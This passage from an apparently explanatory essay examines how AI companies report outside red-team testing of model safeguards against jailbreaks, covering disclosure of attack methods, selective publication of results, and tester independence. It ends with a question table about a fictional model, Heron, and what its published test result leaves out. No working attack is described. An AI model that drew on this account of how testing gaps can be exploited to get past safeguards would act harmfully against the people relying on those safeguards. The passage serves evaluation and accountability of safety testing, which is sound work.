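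Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their attack method, but think that withholding it would be more dangerous, because companies would go on deploying defences that only appear to work. They also want researchers to release defences in a form that others can easily attack. This argument for openness is persuasive for academic defences, which others can study before anyone relies on them, but less so for a jailbreak that currently works on a model with many millions of users, at least until the developer has fixed it.

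Much of what readers need would not help an attacker. A company can publish the number of testers, their hours and queries, the version they attacked, their access, the number of jailbreaks they found and the date of the last one without revealing how any of them worked, so the need to keep methods secret does not justify leaving these out. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked for omissions by comparing reports on three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. GovAI says there is still no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work, and it wants shared benchmarks for safeguards and standard ways of reporting how easily attackers get past them.

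If some details must stay secret, a trusted outsider could read the full report and publish a judgement. That helps only if the outsider is independent, and the developer usually decides who gets access, for how long, and what they may publish. If a company hired five teams and two broke the model, it could block those two techniques and publish only the other three teams' results. Everything it published could be true and still badly mislead readers.

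Commercial relationships can also influence testing, in less obvious ways. OpenAI says that working with the same private testers over several launches lets them learn its policies and refine their attacks, which probably makes them better testers. Repeat work also gives them a reason to want the next contract. A government institute doesn't need the fee but still depends on the developer for access, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI any beforehand. The best protection would be an agreement, made before testing starts, that testers may publish at least their hours, access and overall result, whatever they find.

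### Questions to ask about a published result

Suppose a fictional company, Calder, announces that outside experts made 5,000 adaptive attacks on its new model, Heron, and found no universal jailbreak. A reader asks for details and gets the answers below.

| Question | Calder's answer | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as success? | Detailed answers to at least eight of ten biology questions | An attack that got seven answers would not appear in the result |
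| Which system did the testers attack? | A version from two weeks before release; Calder later loosened one classifier | The released model may be easier to break |
| Has the same team broken anything comparable? | Yes, Heron's predecessor, in nine hours | The testers are competent |
| Did Heron train on this team's attacks? | Yes, on those from the previous launch | Heron may be weaker against a different team |
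| How varied were the attempts? | 50 techniques, each with 100 wordings | The upper bound for similar attacks could be nearly 6% instead of 0.06% |
| How long did the testers have, and were they still making progress? | 400 working hours over three weeks; the best attack got three answers in the first week and six in the last | More time might well have produced a universal jailbreak |
| What access did they have? | They saw which safeguard blocked each attempt, and Calder did not ban them despite 900 flags | An ordinary attacker would probably need longer and many accounts |
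| Were the requests real? | No, but Heron's safeguards block the stand-ins and real requests equally often | The stand-ins are probably adequate |
| Who decided what to publish? | Calder, which hired three teams and described one team's work | The other two may have broken the model |

Calder's announcement is accurate, but it shows only that one capable team, with extra access and no bans, did not fully break an earlier version of Heron in 400 hours. The team was getting closer to a full break when it stopped. Before relying on Heron's safeguards, a customer or regulator should ask for the other two teams' results and for a new test of the released version, with more time and a team whose attacks Heron was not trained on.
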